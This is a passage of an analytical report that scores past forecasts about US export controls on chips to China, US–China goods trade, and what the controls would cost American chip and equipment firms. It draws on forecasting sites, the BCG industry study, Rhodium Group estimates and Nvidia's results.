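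Averaged over the four answers, the 6 March forecast has a Brier score of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better, and the closing forecast scores 0.26. A forecast that nobody would join would have scored 0.50. The crowd beat that benchmark on both dates, but it was much more accurate three weeks before the deadline than at the end. In early March forecasters thought the Dutch decision more likely than not, but someone who looked only at the closing figures in the archive would conclude that they had missed it.

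### Forecasts that controls would keep tightening

After October 2022 many analysts expected further rounds of export controls, and for more than two years they were right. But forecasters who were right about policy could still score badly because of how a question was worded. In July 2023 Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, asked whether Washington would stop unlicensed sales to China of Nvidia's reduced-performance A800 chip before 10 November. BIS released a rule doing so on 17 October, but it took effect 30 days later. On 23 October officials told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement at once, but this did not count because the question considered only the effective date of a published rule. Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) records a final forecast of 10% from 51 people and the answer "No". The forecasters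 earned an excellent score of 0.01, although Nvidia already needed a licence to sell the chip to China.

In *All In*, Rhodium Group's analysts concluded from the October 2023 rules that restrictions would tighten as Chinese chipmaking advanced, and that chip designers should not bother making a high-performance chip for China because the rules would catch up with it. Nvidia went ahead with the H20 anyway. The forecast proved right in December 2024, when Washington put export controls on high-bandwidth memory, and again in April 2025, when it stopped sales of the H20. It held for about 21 months, but by August 2025 Washington was licensing the H20 again, and in January 2026 it opened the door to the H200.

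Forecasts of steady tightening make sense if governments use export controls only for security. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes that older practice, in which officials changed controls when the threat or the technology changed and never traded them for something else. Under that practice, controls on China would ease only if China became less threatening or the technology became harmless. But Trump linked relief for ZTE to trade talks in May 2018, so forecasters who knew of that case had reason to give bargaining some weight in a second Trump term.

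Rhodium Group changed its approach quickly. *Back to the Future*, from July 2025, separated "foundational" controls, meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking, from "transactional" ones, which Washington would trade away. The analysts also contrasted Biden's policy of freezing China at a fixed level of chip with a "sliding scale", on which Washington would allow better American chips as Huawei's improved. From this they made several predictions:

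- **Chips.** Nvidia might be allowed to sell still more advanced products. It was, five months later.
- **Equipment.** They suspected that the main equipment controls would stay, and these have.
- **Ownership.** They listed a draft of the Affiliates Rule, which BIS published that September and then suspended.
- **Remote access.** They thought worries about Malaysia and Singapore could lead to stricter licensing there. The November 2026 rule did this.
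- **Demand.** They expected Nvidia to have no trouble finding buyers for the H20 in the near term. This was wrong almost at once. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" the same month, according to Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026).

Rhodium Group hedged most of these forecasts and gave few dates, but its distinction between the two kinds of control matched events over the next 16 months better than any forecast that controls would move in a single direction. Its analysts listed the assumption that Beijing would not intervene as doubtful, but still overestimated demand.

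In August, RANE (2025) expected the H20 deal to embolden Beijing to seek easier controls on AI hardware. Controls did ease, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that it was less eager for finished American chips than this forecast implied. Also in August, Trump hinted that Nvidia might sell China a cut-down version of its best Blackwell processor (Fortune, 2025), but he chose the older H200 instead.

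| Forecast | Direction | Instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2019: broad AI controls would do damage | Cannot be judged: no broad controls | Cannot be judged | Cannot be judged |
| Ren, 2021: Huawei stays listed | Right | Right | Right so far |
| Wolf, 2023: Japan and the Netherlands go public | Right | Right | Right |
| Rhodium Group, 2023: controls tighten as China advances | Right until mid-2025, then mixed | Right | Cannot be judged |
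| Rhodium Group, 2025: chips may ease, equipment controls stay | Right | Right | Cannot be judged |
| RANE, 2025: Beijing seeks easier controls | Partly right | Right | Cannot be judged |

### Who gave the reversals a probability

Metaculus users made the best early forecast of a reopening. *Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* (2023), which opened on the site in March 2023, drew forecasts of 5% for exports to China before 2024, 40% before 2026 and 60% before 2032. These figures probably date from 2023, when most commentary was about the next round of restrictions, because the 2024 option was still open. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that "minimal" shipments of the H200, which is well above the 2022 thresholds, had begun. If only licensed sales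 count, the reopening came a few months after the 2026 cutoff, and users had thought it more likely than not by 2032. If smuggled chips count, the answer would have been yes much earlier.

Forecasts made closer to the reversals were worse. Early in 2025, traders in Manifold's play-money market *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls?* gave the rule a 66% chance of surviving until the end of July. The market's creator resolved it as no because the Commerce Department had dropped the rule in May without a similar replacement. In April, the price in another Manifold market, *US bans TSMC from selling advanced AI chips to all Chinese companies*, was 60%, and it later fell to 3%.

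The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Washington would introduce new, broad controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights between May and December 2025. A user's page in the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* implies that the crowd put the probability at 55% on 9 May, four days before the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the diffusion rule. The initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* shows a final forecast of 5%, and Washington introduced no such controls. The question excluded measures against a single country, so a new rule aimed only at China would not have counted.

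The table uses an early forecast wherever one survives. The last column scores the status-quo benchmark.

| Event | Crowd | Happened? | Crowd's Brier score | No-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five chipmakers restricted in 2021 | 36% | No | 0.13 | 0 |
| Japan joins by 31 March 2023 | 57% | Yes | 0.18 | 1 |
| Netherlands joins | 58% | Yes | 0.18 | 1 |
| South Korea joins | 25% | No | 0.06 | 0 |
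| Another country joins | 16% | No | 0.03 | 0 |
| Licensed sales of 2022-controlled chips before 2026 | 40% | No | 0.16 | 0 |
| The same before 2032 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 1 |
| Diffusion rule survives to July 2025 | 66% | No | 0.44 | 1 |
| TSMC barred from selling AI chips to all Chinese firms in 2025 | 60% | No | 0.36 | 0 |
| New broad controls, May–December 2025 | 55% | No | 0.30 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.20 | 0.40 |

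The crowds did twice as well as a forecast of no change, but only slightly better than the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%. Ten forecasts are too few for a firm conclusion, and two of them were market prices set by a handful of traders. Still, all three forecasts from spring 2025 gave a probability above 50% to controls staying in place or expanding, and all three were wrong. Forecasters seem to have expected the tightening of the previous several years to continue.

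One more forecast is hard to place in the table. In December 2024, 73 users answering Metaculus' *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software* gave a 75% chance that it would do so before 2026. The diffusion rule, published the following month, controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models, but officials never enforced it. The forecast scores 0.06 if publishing the rule is enough, and 0.56 if officials had to enforce it. The rule was the closest Washington came to the broad control on AI software that people had feared in 2018, when the law on emerging technologies was passed.

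Prediction markets also struggled to forecast H200 deliveries to China after Washington approved them, because Beijing still had to let the chips in. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, the price of a contract on deliveries before 2027 jumped from 7% to 79% on 19 May 2026 with no news to explain it, according to Octagon AI, which summarises prediction markets. Small shipments had begun by July. The jump may reflect private information or just thin trading, so neither price is strong evidence of what informed people believed.

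Washington tightened some controls while easing others. In 2026 BIS issued guidance that the licence requirement also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, closing a gap that Quartz (2026) linked to the unenforced diffusion rule, and on 16 November it issued the rule on remote access. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026), although Washington still permitted the sales (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). A forecaster who had correctly predicted that Washington would permit the sales would still have been wrong about whether China could buy the chip.

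In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* gave a 24% chance that by April 2027 Nvidia would be selling its best chips there, as it did before the 2022 controls. The market's creator has had to explain in the comments what "top" means. For the market to resolve yes, Washington would now have to drop its presumption of denial for chips above the H200, and Nvidia would have to change its mind, within four months.

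## How far trade and chip sales would fall

Governments can tighten export controls without reducing trade much, and trade can fall sharply in a year with no new chip rule, so forecasts of trade and chip sales need to be scored separately from forecasts of policy. Most of these trade and sales forecasts come from Foretell, which later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Between May 2020 and April 2021, its staff opened a dozen questions about US–China goods trade and about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Each question offered five ranges, and forecasters gave a probability for each range.

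As a benchmark, a guesser who gives each of the five ranges a 20% chance scores 0.80 on the Brier scale (0 to 2) and between 0.10 and 0.30 on the ranked probability score (0 to 1), depending on which range turns out to be correct.

| Quantity | Question closed | Crowd's likeliest range | Actual value | Crowd's chance for the actual range | Brier | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade, 2021 | March 2021 | $480–560bn | $657bn | 9% | 1.14 | 0.31 |
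| Goods trade, 2022 | November 2021 | $525–650bn | $650–775bn | 30% | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Chinese equipment imports, 2021 | March 2021 | $20–30bn | $44.4bn | 15% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2021 | March 2021 | $300–340bn | Over $380bn | 8% | 1.16 | 0.33 |
| China's share of top equipment makers' revenue, 2021 | April 2021 | 25–30% | 25–30% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Goods trade, 2020 | September 2020 | $450–600bn | $560bn | 60% | 0.23 | 0.02 |
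| Chinese equipment imports, 2022 | January 2023 | $35–45bn | $35–45bn | 53% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Chinese chip imports, 2022 | January 2023 | $380–410bn | Over $410bn | 36% | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| US chip exports to China, 2022 | January 2023 | $8.5–10bn | $8.5–10bn | 71% | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| US equipment exports to China, 2022 | January 2023 | $6–7bn | $5.87bn | 30% | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The closing date accounts for much of the difference between these scores. The first five questions in the table and the one on chip exports in the first half of 2021, which scored 1.02, closed with most or all of the period still ahead. These six averaged 0.92 on the Brier scale, a little worse than guessing, and 0.23 on the ranked score, where guessing would have scored 0.22. The five questions that stayed open until late in the year averaged 0.41 on the Brier scale.

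### Why the forecasts for 2021 were too low

Forecasters expected goods trade of $524 billion in 2021, on average. The actual total was $657.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

Forecasters may have erred partly because they started from a low estimate. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020) in September 2020, its staff told forecasters that the first eight months put 2020 "on pace for $498 billion". That estimate assumed trade would continue at the same rate, but trade picked up and the year ended at $560 billion. Forecasters had more than three weeks to take the new figure into account before the question closed, yet the range they considered most likely for 2021 still stopped at $560 billion. The 69 participants made only 97 forecasts, so at least 41 of them never updated their first one.

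On average, forecasters underestimated China's imports of both chipmaking equipment and chips. For equipment, 59 people made 71 forecasts on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *What will be the value, in dollars, of all Chinese imports*. Their mean forecast was $33 billion, and the actual value was $44.4 billion. The initiative's mean forecast for chip imports was $325 billion, and the actual value passed $380 billion. Both means date from before the full 2020 data were available.

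Outdated data can't fully explain the low forecast, because there was also a global chip boom. Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment rose 44% in 2021 and sales to China rose 58%, according to Semiconductor Digest, which puts the China total at $29.6 billion. The customs figure is much higher, at $44.4 billion, because the customs codes also cover items such as spare parts and machines for making display panels. The crowd's forecast of $33 billion looks fairly good when compared with the industry figure.

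American policy also raised sales for a while, because buyers who expect to lose a supplier order early. USITC, the US government's trade commission, reports that American chip exports to China grew in 2021 partly because Huawei and SMIC were stockpiling. The questions on chipmaking equipment all mentioned that Washington was considering steps to reduce exports, and any forecaster who concluded from this that sales would fall the next year got the direction of the short-run effect wrong.

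The crowd did much better on another question in the same cluster that closed nearly as early. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue* (2020) asked how much of the revenue of the five largest chip equipment makers (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML) would come from China in 2021. The crowd gave a 44% probability to the correct range. A boom raises sales to China and to everyone else together, so China's share is easier to forecast than total sales to China. The share is also more relevant to decoupling.

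### Questions that stayed open too long

The question on American chip exports in 2022 has the best score in the table, but that score is almost no evidence of foresight. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports* (2021), the question opened in April 2021 and closed on 1 January 2023. By then the US government had published its monthly trade figures up to October, so the final crowd forecast of 71% mostly shows that forecasters could add up ten months of exports and estimate the other two.

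US chip exports to China fell by about $2.9 billion in 2022, erasing the previous year's growth, according to a US–China Business Council count reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls, Other Factors Slow Chip Exports to China, Report Says* (2023). The council blamed the October controls in part, along with lockdowns, weak demand for chips, and Chinese customers who had begun to prefer other suppliers because Washington used controls so often. Only part of the decline was therefore due to decoupling.

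The 2022 equipment question has the same flaw. The crowd put 53% on the correct range, but the RAND Forecasting Initiative kept the question open until the same January morning. It is fairer to treat both questions as tests of whether forecasters kept up with the data, and the crowd's results were mixed. The South China Morning Post reported in December 2022 that China had imported $381.2 billion of chips in the first 11 months, or about $34.7 billion a month. Imports would have had to fall below $29 billion in December for the year's total to be $410 billion or less. The crowd still gave only a 36% chance to a total above $410 billion, which was the outcome.

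American equipment exports were the only case in which the result fell below the range the crowd thought most likely. The United States imposed new controls in October 2022, and its equipment exports to China fell by 50% from a year earlier in the fourth quarter, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*. Dutch exports fell by 44% and Japanese exports by 16%. Bloomberg's *China’s Imports of Chip-Making Gear Drop to Lowest Since Mid-2020* (2022) attributed the slump to collapsing demand for electronics as well as to the American rules. The Dutch and Japanese falls support that explanation, because neither government had yet agreed to join the controls.

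The slump didn't last. Sales of chipmaking equipment to China fell only 5% over the whole of 2022, to $28.3 billion, according to the industry association SEMI (2023). China's imports of this equipment grew again in 2023, led by lithography machines (*China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*).

One more question in the cluster, on American equipment exports in the first half of 2021, has no score because the RAND Forecasting Initiative voided it over a data error. The staff later warned forecasters that adding "re-exports" to "exports" in the United Nations database would count some machines twice.

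### The crowd against the trend

In a March 2021 test of the Foretell crowd's forecasts, Michael Page divided each error by the width of the past trend's 95% confidence interval. For US–China trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion, the trend projected $635 billion, and the actual total was $560 billion. The interval was $151 billion wide, so the crowd's error was 0.3 of that width and the trend's was 0.5.

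Across the 16 questions, CSET reports an average error of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the trend (0.55 further down the same post). The crowd did better than the trend on eight questions, worse on three and tied on five (a difference of less than 0.1). In another published version of the test, the errors are 0.28 and 0.54, so the crowd is comfortably ahead in both.

Page cautioned that the sample was small and that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions had also stayed open during the period they were about. Page re-ran the worst of these using earlier crowd forecasts, found no material difference, and promised that Foretell would in future close questions before the period began. The question on 2022 goods trade closed in time, but the four questions on 2022 chip and equipment sales, which opened the next month, did not.

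He also noticed that four of the crowd's biggest misses came from two subjects. Forecasters expected the Defense Department to spend more on AI than the trend implied, but it spent less. They expected facial recognition to keep attracting money and controversy at the usual rate, but both dropped.

Goods trade in 2021 came too late to be included in the test, but the crowd would have done badly on it. In October 2020 the trend pointed to about $647 billion for 2021, which was only $10 billion off. The crowd's forecast of $524 billion was off by $133 billion, and even repeating the 2020 figure would have been closer, with a miss of $97 billion. Dividing the misses by the interval of $156 billion gives errors of 0.85 for the crowd and 0.07 for the trend. Adding this as a seventeenth question would bring the average error to roughly 0.37 for the crowd and 0.53 for the trend. The crowd would still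 be more accurate overall, but on goods trade it beat the trend in one year and did much worse in the next.

### Breaking a scenario into numbers

The trade questions were meant to be used together with others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and two co-authors had noted that a question precise enough to score is usually too small to settle a big argument. *Future Indices*, the October 2020 brief by Page and colleagues that explains Foretell's purpose, responds to this problem by using a set of small questions to address a big one.

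1. Write a scenario for the world three to seven years ahead.
2. List its predictors, the nearer trends that would lead there, such as rising US–China tension.
3. Find quantities that stand in for each predictor.
4. Collect past values, extend the trend, and ask the crowd for a forecast.
5. Scale the gap between crowd and trend as in Page's test, and average the results for each predictor.

The predictors of rising tension departed from their trends by 0.9 for falling trade, 1.1 for fewer Chinese nationals receiving O visas (for people of extraordinary ability), 0.5 for worsening American opinion of China, and 0 for Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. The average is 0.6, a moderate departure, or 0.8 if trade gets half the weight. Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into a probability for each scenario because they thought that would magnify the errors and add little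 insight.

The study considered three scenarios for 2025. In "Virtually Integrated", tensions ease, AI thrives and skilled people work remotely across borders. In "Domestic & Securitized", tensions rise and the economy sinks, leaving the AI industry dependent on defence money. In "Tense Economic-Security Balance", tensions rise and the AI industry booms, but commercial and security aims constantly conflict and there is a deep rift between the industry and the Pentagon. The numbers made the first scenario look less likely and mildly favoured the third over the second, based on a figure of 0.2 for commercial AI investment.

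The third scenario is the closest to what happened. AI boomed, and in August 2025 the US government was licensing sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in exchange for 15% of the proceeds, a direct conflict between commerce and security. The scenario's rift with the Pentagon fits 2025 less well, since the Defense Department gave contracts to four leading AI developers that July.

Page and colleagues had a good sense of where things were going, but the indicators that were supposed to supply it were unreliable. Two predictors pointed towards the tense scenarios, and one of them, Defense Department spending on AI, turned out to move the other way. Trade, one of the two strongest signals of tension, was back on its old trend within a year. The largest departure (5.2, for remote software jobs) favoured the scenario that didn't happen.

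### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Good Judgment Open later asked about the same subject, and about 40 people answered each question. The table compares the crowds' forecasts with a forecast that trade would match its level in the same quarter of the previous year.

| Quantity | Outcome | Crowd's chance for the outcome | Crowd's Brier score | No-change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods trade, first quarter of 2024 | Within 5% of a year earlier | 49% | 0.40 | 0 |
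| Goods trade, first quarter of 2025 | Within 5% of a year earlier | 46% | 0.43 | 0 |
| US exports to China, second quarter of 2025 | $22–26bn, down from $33.9bn | 35% | 0.57 | 2 |
| Goods trade, third quarter of 2025 | Almost certainly down by over 25% | 44% | 0.42 | 2 |

All four questions closed as the quarter ended, when forecasters had official figures for about one of its three months. In early 2024, the crowd on Good Judgment Open's *What will be total value of US/China trade in goods* leaned towards a fall that didn't happen. A year later, the crowd on Good Judgment Open's *What will be total value of US/China trade in goods* (2024) leaned towards a rise and gave a 37% chance to growth of more than 5%. This had some basis, since American companies were rushing to import ahead of tariffs, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time.

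Good Judgment Open's *What will be the value of US exports to China* (2025) opened in April 2025, and its forecasters split evenly between the correct range and the one above it. By the third quarter, forecasters on the site's *What will be the total value of US-China trade in goods* (2025) rated a fall of more than 25% the most likely single answer, though they still gave a 19% chance to no real change.

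That last outcome is an inference from annual totals. The export and import figures in Jabil's *U.S.-China Goods Deficit Widens to $295 Billion, Tariff Retaliations Mount* (2025) add up to $583 billion of goods trade in 2024, and those in Opportimes' *Increase in the US trade deficit* (2026) add up to $415 billion in 2025. Both sources use US government data. Trade fell by 29% over the year even though the first quarter was flat, so it must have fallen by well over a third in the remaining nine months.

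Averaged over the four questions, the crowds scored 0.45 and the no-change forecast scored 1.0, where lower is better. The no-change forecast was exactly right on two questions and completely wrong on the other two. The crowds were never very confident in any outcome, which improves scores considerably in a year with a sudden change.

### Wrong, or only early?

By 2025, trade had fallen well below the crowd's average forecasts for 2020 and 2021. Someone who predicted in 2020 that it would drop towards $500 billion could argue that the drop only came later than they expected.

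The 2025 fall in trade counts as decoupling in a way that a pandemic slump would not, because it was deliberate and came from a tariff war, the cause forecasters had worried about. The fall was also large. Monthly American imports from China went from $45.9 billion in December 2021, after seasonal adjustment (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2022), to $19.4 billion in June 2025 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2025). The deficit with China has stayed low in 2026, at $41.6 billion in the second quarter (TrendForce, *United States*, 2026), compared with a quarterly average of about $74 billion in 2024.

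But the forecasts were for specific dates, and trade did not fall below the crowd's figure for 2021 until four years later. The crowd was forecasting about 15 months ahead. Fye and colleagues' timing rule for technology forecasts allows an error of 30% of the forecast's length, which here would have been less than five months. An importer that moved its suppliers out of China in early 2021 because of the crowd's forecast would have done so in a year when trade grew by 17%.

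How far trade has fallen also depends on whose figures one uses and where one starts. The Federal Reserve's *Did the U.S. Bilateral Goods Deficit With China Increase or Decrease* (2021) found that the deficit shrank by $64 billion between 2017 and 2020 in American data but grew by $39 billion in Chinese data. Importers who undervalue goods to avoid tariffs lower only the American figure, so some of the early "decoupling" may reflect underreporting rather than less trade. Trade had also fallen short of expectations from a decade earlier before any crowd was asked to forecast it. A baseline forecast published by China-US Focus put two-way trade in 2022 at $1.6 trillion in 2011 prices, with services making up a tenth. Even in the record year, goods trade reached barely half of what that forecast implies.

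Some Chinese goods now probably reach American buyers through other countries. In July 2026, imports from Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand were all the highest on record, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). Rerouting can't account for all of that. The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026) shows that imports of computers and computer accessories together rose by more than total goods imports that month. This looks like a result of the AI building boom, and much of that hardware comes from Taiwan and South Korea. The country totals don't separate rerouted Chinese goods from AI hardware.

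It is therefore fair to call the goods-trade forecasts "early", because they got the direction right but the dates wrong. That doesn't excuse the forecasts for chipmaking equipment. Chinese purchases exceeded the crowd's forecast in 2021, dipped at the end of 2022 and were growing again in 2023, with the strictest American controls already in force.

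## What the controls would cost American chip firms

The debate in Washington over lost chip sales is partly about research. American chip firms earn much of their revenue abroad and spend a large part of it designing the next generation of chips, so a control that drives away Chinese customers might eventually weaken the firms it was meant to keep ahead. Analysts who estimate this damage generally assume that a restriction removes some Chinese sales, that firms cut research as their revenue falls, and that foreign rivals then take business from them in other countries too. An error in any of these assumptions carries through to the final estimate.

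### The Boston Consulting Group study

Varas and Varadarajan (2020) published the best-known forecast of this kind, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, in March. Both were senior partners at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, commissioned the work.

They divided world chip sales in 2018 into 32 product types and estimated how much of each type Chinese device makers bought. The total was $109 billion, or 23% of the world market, and American firms supplied about $49 billion of it. Chips for iPhones assembled in China did not count, because the customer is Apple. Then they set rules for how far Chinese buyers would switch suppliers:

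- Companies on the Entity List would stop buying American chips altogether.
- Other Chinese companies would replace 50–100% of their American chips in any product type where a non-American supplier had at least 10% of the world market.
- They would replace 30–40% where no single rival was that large but the small ones together reached 10%.
- They would replace nothing where American firms held more than 90% of the market, as they did in GPUs.

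By these rules, American firms would lose over half of their business with Chinese device makers even if Washington added no new restrictions. Firms that kept research spending at a fixed share of revenue would cut it by 13%, and firms that also protected their shareholders' returns might cut it by 25%. About $8 billion of the $36 billion in lost revenue would come from rivals catching up in other countries.

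The table compares the forecasts with the outcome. The 2024 figures come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025), and the 2025 figures come from *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) by LaRocca, the association's research director.

| American chip firms | 2018 | Forecast if the restrictions of early 2020 stayed | Forecast under a full ban | 2024 | 2025 |
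|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| Revenue | $226bn | $190bn | $143bn | $318bn | $425bn |
| Research spending | $40bn | $30–35bn | $16–28bn | $70bn | $77bn |

Varas and Varadarajan expected the losses to take three to five years to arrive, with most of the damage from existing restrictions coming within two or three. They expected a full ban to give South Korea the lead within a few years, and perhaps China later.

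### What happened instead

The restrictions of early 2020 stayed and Washington added many more, which should have made the losses larger, but the American share rose to its highest level since 1984. The AI boom can't explain all of this, because the association's growth rates imply that American firms already had about 50% of the market and $265 billion of revenue in 2023. A forecast that the share would stay at 48% would have been five points too low for 2025, while BCG's forecast was 13 points too low. The two sets of figures come from different market-research firms, but that probably explains at most a small part of the 13-point gap.

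Varas and Varadarajan also predicted that the industry's revenue, which had grown 10% a year from 2013 to 2018, would probably start to fall. This can be checked without estimating what revenue would have been without the controls. Revenue grew by about 9% a year from 2018 to 2025, so the prediction was wrong.

One reason may be that US rules soon stopped matching either scenario. In both, Huawei's orders go to other suppliers in China, the rest of Asia and Europe. Two months after the study came out, the foreign direct product rule barred many of those suppliers from serving Huawei. American firms still lost a customer, but their rivals gained much less than the model assumed.

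South Korea had 24% of the market in 2018 and 21% in 2024. DIGITIMES's *Global semiconductor industry, 2026* projects that South Korea will come close to the United States this year, but only among companies that both design and manufacture chips, which excludes Nvidia. The projected gain comes from a memory shortage, not from Chinese buyers turning away from American suppliers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022) was a second pessimistic industry forecast. It put the American share of chip-design revenue at 46% in 2020 and projected a fall to 36% by 2030 if planners took no action. That date is still four years away, but total sales, a different measure, have so far moved the other way.

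Other publications used the BCG study, so readers could easily have thought that several groups had reached its figures independently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Costs of U.S.-China Economic Decoupling*, a 2021 fact sheet, cites the study. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* repeats the study's numbers but gives a loss of 18 percentage points of market share as "18 percent", which would leave American firms with about 39% of the market instead of 30%.

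### The comparison that would settle it

A defender of the forecast can fairly say that it was about the difference the controls would make:

loss = sales without controls − sales with controls

The record contains only total sales. If the AI boom raised American chip firms' sales by more than the controls reduced them, the total would grow despite the loss.

If American revenue of $425 billion in 2025 was 16% lower than it would have been without controls, it would otherwise have been about $506 billion. The American share without controls would then have been 64% if rivals picked up all of the missing $81 billion, or 58% if nobody did. Both are far above the share in any year since 1984. That doesn't disprove a loss of 16%, but anyone who believes in it has to explain why American firms were about to reach a share they had not had in four decades.

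A smaller loss is possible, but the industry total is a poor way to detect it. Sales rose everywhere in the boom. According to an association release carried by Design & Reuse, April 2026 sales were up from a year earlier by 132% in the Americas, 89% in China, 61% in Europe and 24% in Japan. A single company also dominates the American figure. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was about $57 billion, more than half of what the whole American industry earned in an average quarter that year, although Nvidia's figure includes complete systems as well as chips. Other American firms could have lost business in China without much visible effect on the total.

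A better test would compare changes in American suppliers' market share in China and elsewhere, for the same product and the same kind of customer, so that the boom affected both sides of the comparison. The Semiconductor Industry Association's figures for 2024 allow a rough version. American firms had 50.7% of chip sales in China and between 45% and 51% in each of the other regions. If Chinese buyers had been switching away from American suppliers in large numbers, the Chinese figure should have been lower.

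The measure of chip sales in China counts every chip shipped to a factory there, including those for Apple. In 2018 Chinese device makers accounted for only about $109 billion of the roughly $160 billion total. Varas and Varadarajan found no complete public data on which chips Chinese companies buy from which suppliers, and had to estimate even their starting point. Without such data nobody can measure the loss they predicted, so their forecast can be graded only on the levels it gave for share, revenue and research.

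### Equipment makers

Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place*, a response to the October 2022 rules, gives a narrower estimate for the firms that make chipmaking equipment. It calculates their lost sales in two ways.

The analysts began with the $16.2 billion a year that Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Teradyne reported earning in China. Chinese-owned factories working at 22 nanometres or below, the ones most likely to need restricted machines, had about 9% of the country's capacity, so the analysts assumed that 9% of the revenue, or $1.4 billion, was at risk. Including foreign-owned factories in China raised the share to 32% and the loss to $5.2 billion. A second method, based on forecasts of those factories' equipment spending in 2022 and 2023, gave a loss of between $2.8 billion and $4.7 billion a year. The highest estimate was about a tenth of the four companies' worldwide revenue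 of $53 billion.

The companies' Chinese business did not shrink. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study funded by the RAND Corporation, the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan also did better in China than elsewhere.

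This does not refute Rhodium Group's estimate, which covered the sales of advanced machines that the rules would block, not the change in total sales. Chinese factories bought fewer advanced machines than they would have without the rules, but many more older ones. They also stockpiled, as Chinese chip buyers had done in 2021. Rhodium Group's forecast of Chinese spending, which it took from industry data, was more clearly wrong. It showed a drop from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $15.4 billion in 2023, but China's equipment imports grew in 2023.

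Rhodium Group noted that suppliers had order backlogs of more than a year and might sell the machines blocked from China to other customers. CSIS argues that this is what happened. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company models world demand for silicon wafers without a separate China element, because it does not matter which country makes them. World equipment sales grew by 15% in 2025 to $135 billion, according to SEMI (2026). To measure the real loss, an analyst would have to trace whether machines that Chinese factories could not buy went to factories in Taiwan or Texas, and whether they sold at the same price.

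Because of the stockpiling, however, the figures up to 2024 make the suppliers look stronger than they are, since Chinese factories bought early what they would otherwise have bought later. The heads of ASML and of ASM, another Dutch equipment maker, both said in July 2024 that Chinese orders would probably fall while customers absorbed what they had bought.

The controls also shifted some work out of American factories, an effect that none of these models includes. In 2016 the three American firms' sales to China were about 1.1 times American equipment exports to China, so nearly everything shipped from the United States. The ratio rose to 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that firms had moved shipments abroad partly because the early rules applied only to goods leaving the United States. KLA's chief executive said in 2020 that the rules then in force would affect machines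 made in California, but not those from Israel or Singapore. BCG calculated job losses from lost revenue, so its method would miss the work that American factories lost while the companies kept their revenue.

### Nvidia

In May 2025, after Washington began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use. It forecast $45 billion of revenue for the following quarter and said the figure would have been about $8 billion higher without the restriction. The industry-wide forecasts lack this kind of comparison between the same period with and without the control.

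Eighteen months later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing.

How much Nvidia is losing now depends on whether it could have made more chips. It designed the H20 specifically for China, so the unsold stock was a real cost. But if factory capacity limits its output, Nvidia can sell the more powerful chips that don't go to China to American customers instead, and it loses little. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, which suggests that getting enough parts is a serious constraint. American controls also don't account for all of the missing Chinese revenue,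 because Beijing has held back purchases that Washington would allow.

### ITIF's model of a full break

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants export controls kept to a minimum, published a newer model, *Decoupling Risks*, in November 2025. In it, American firms lose all their Chinese sales at once, about $77 billion on 2024 figures, and their research spending falls by about $14 billion, or 24%. In milder versions, they lose 50%, 25% or 10% of their Chinese revenue.

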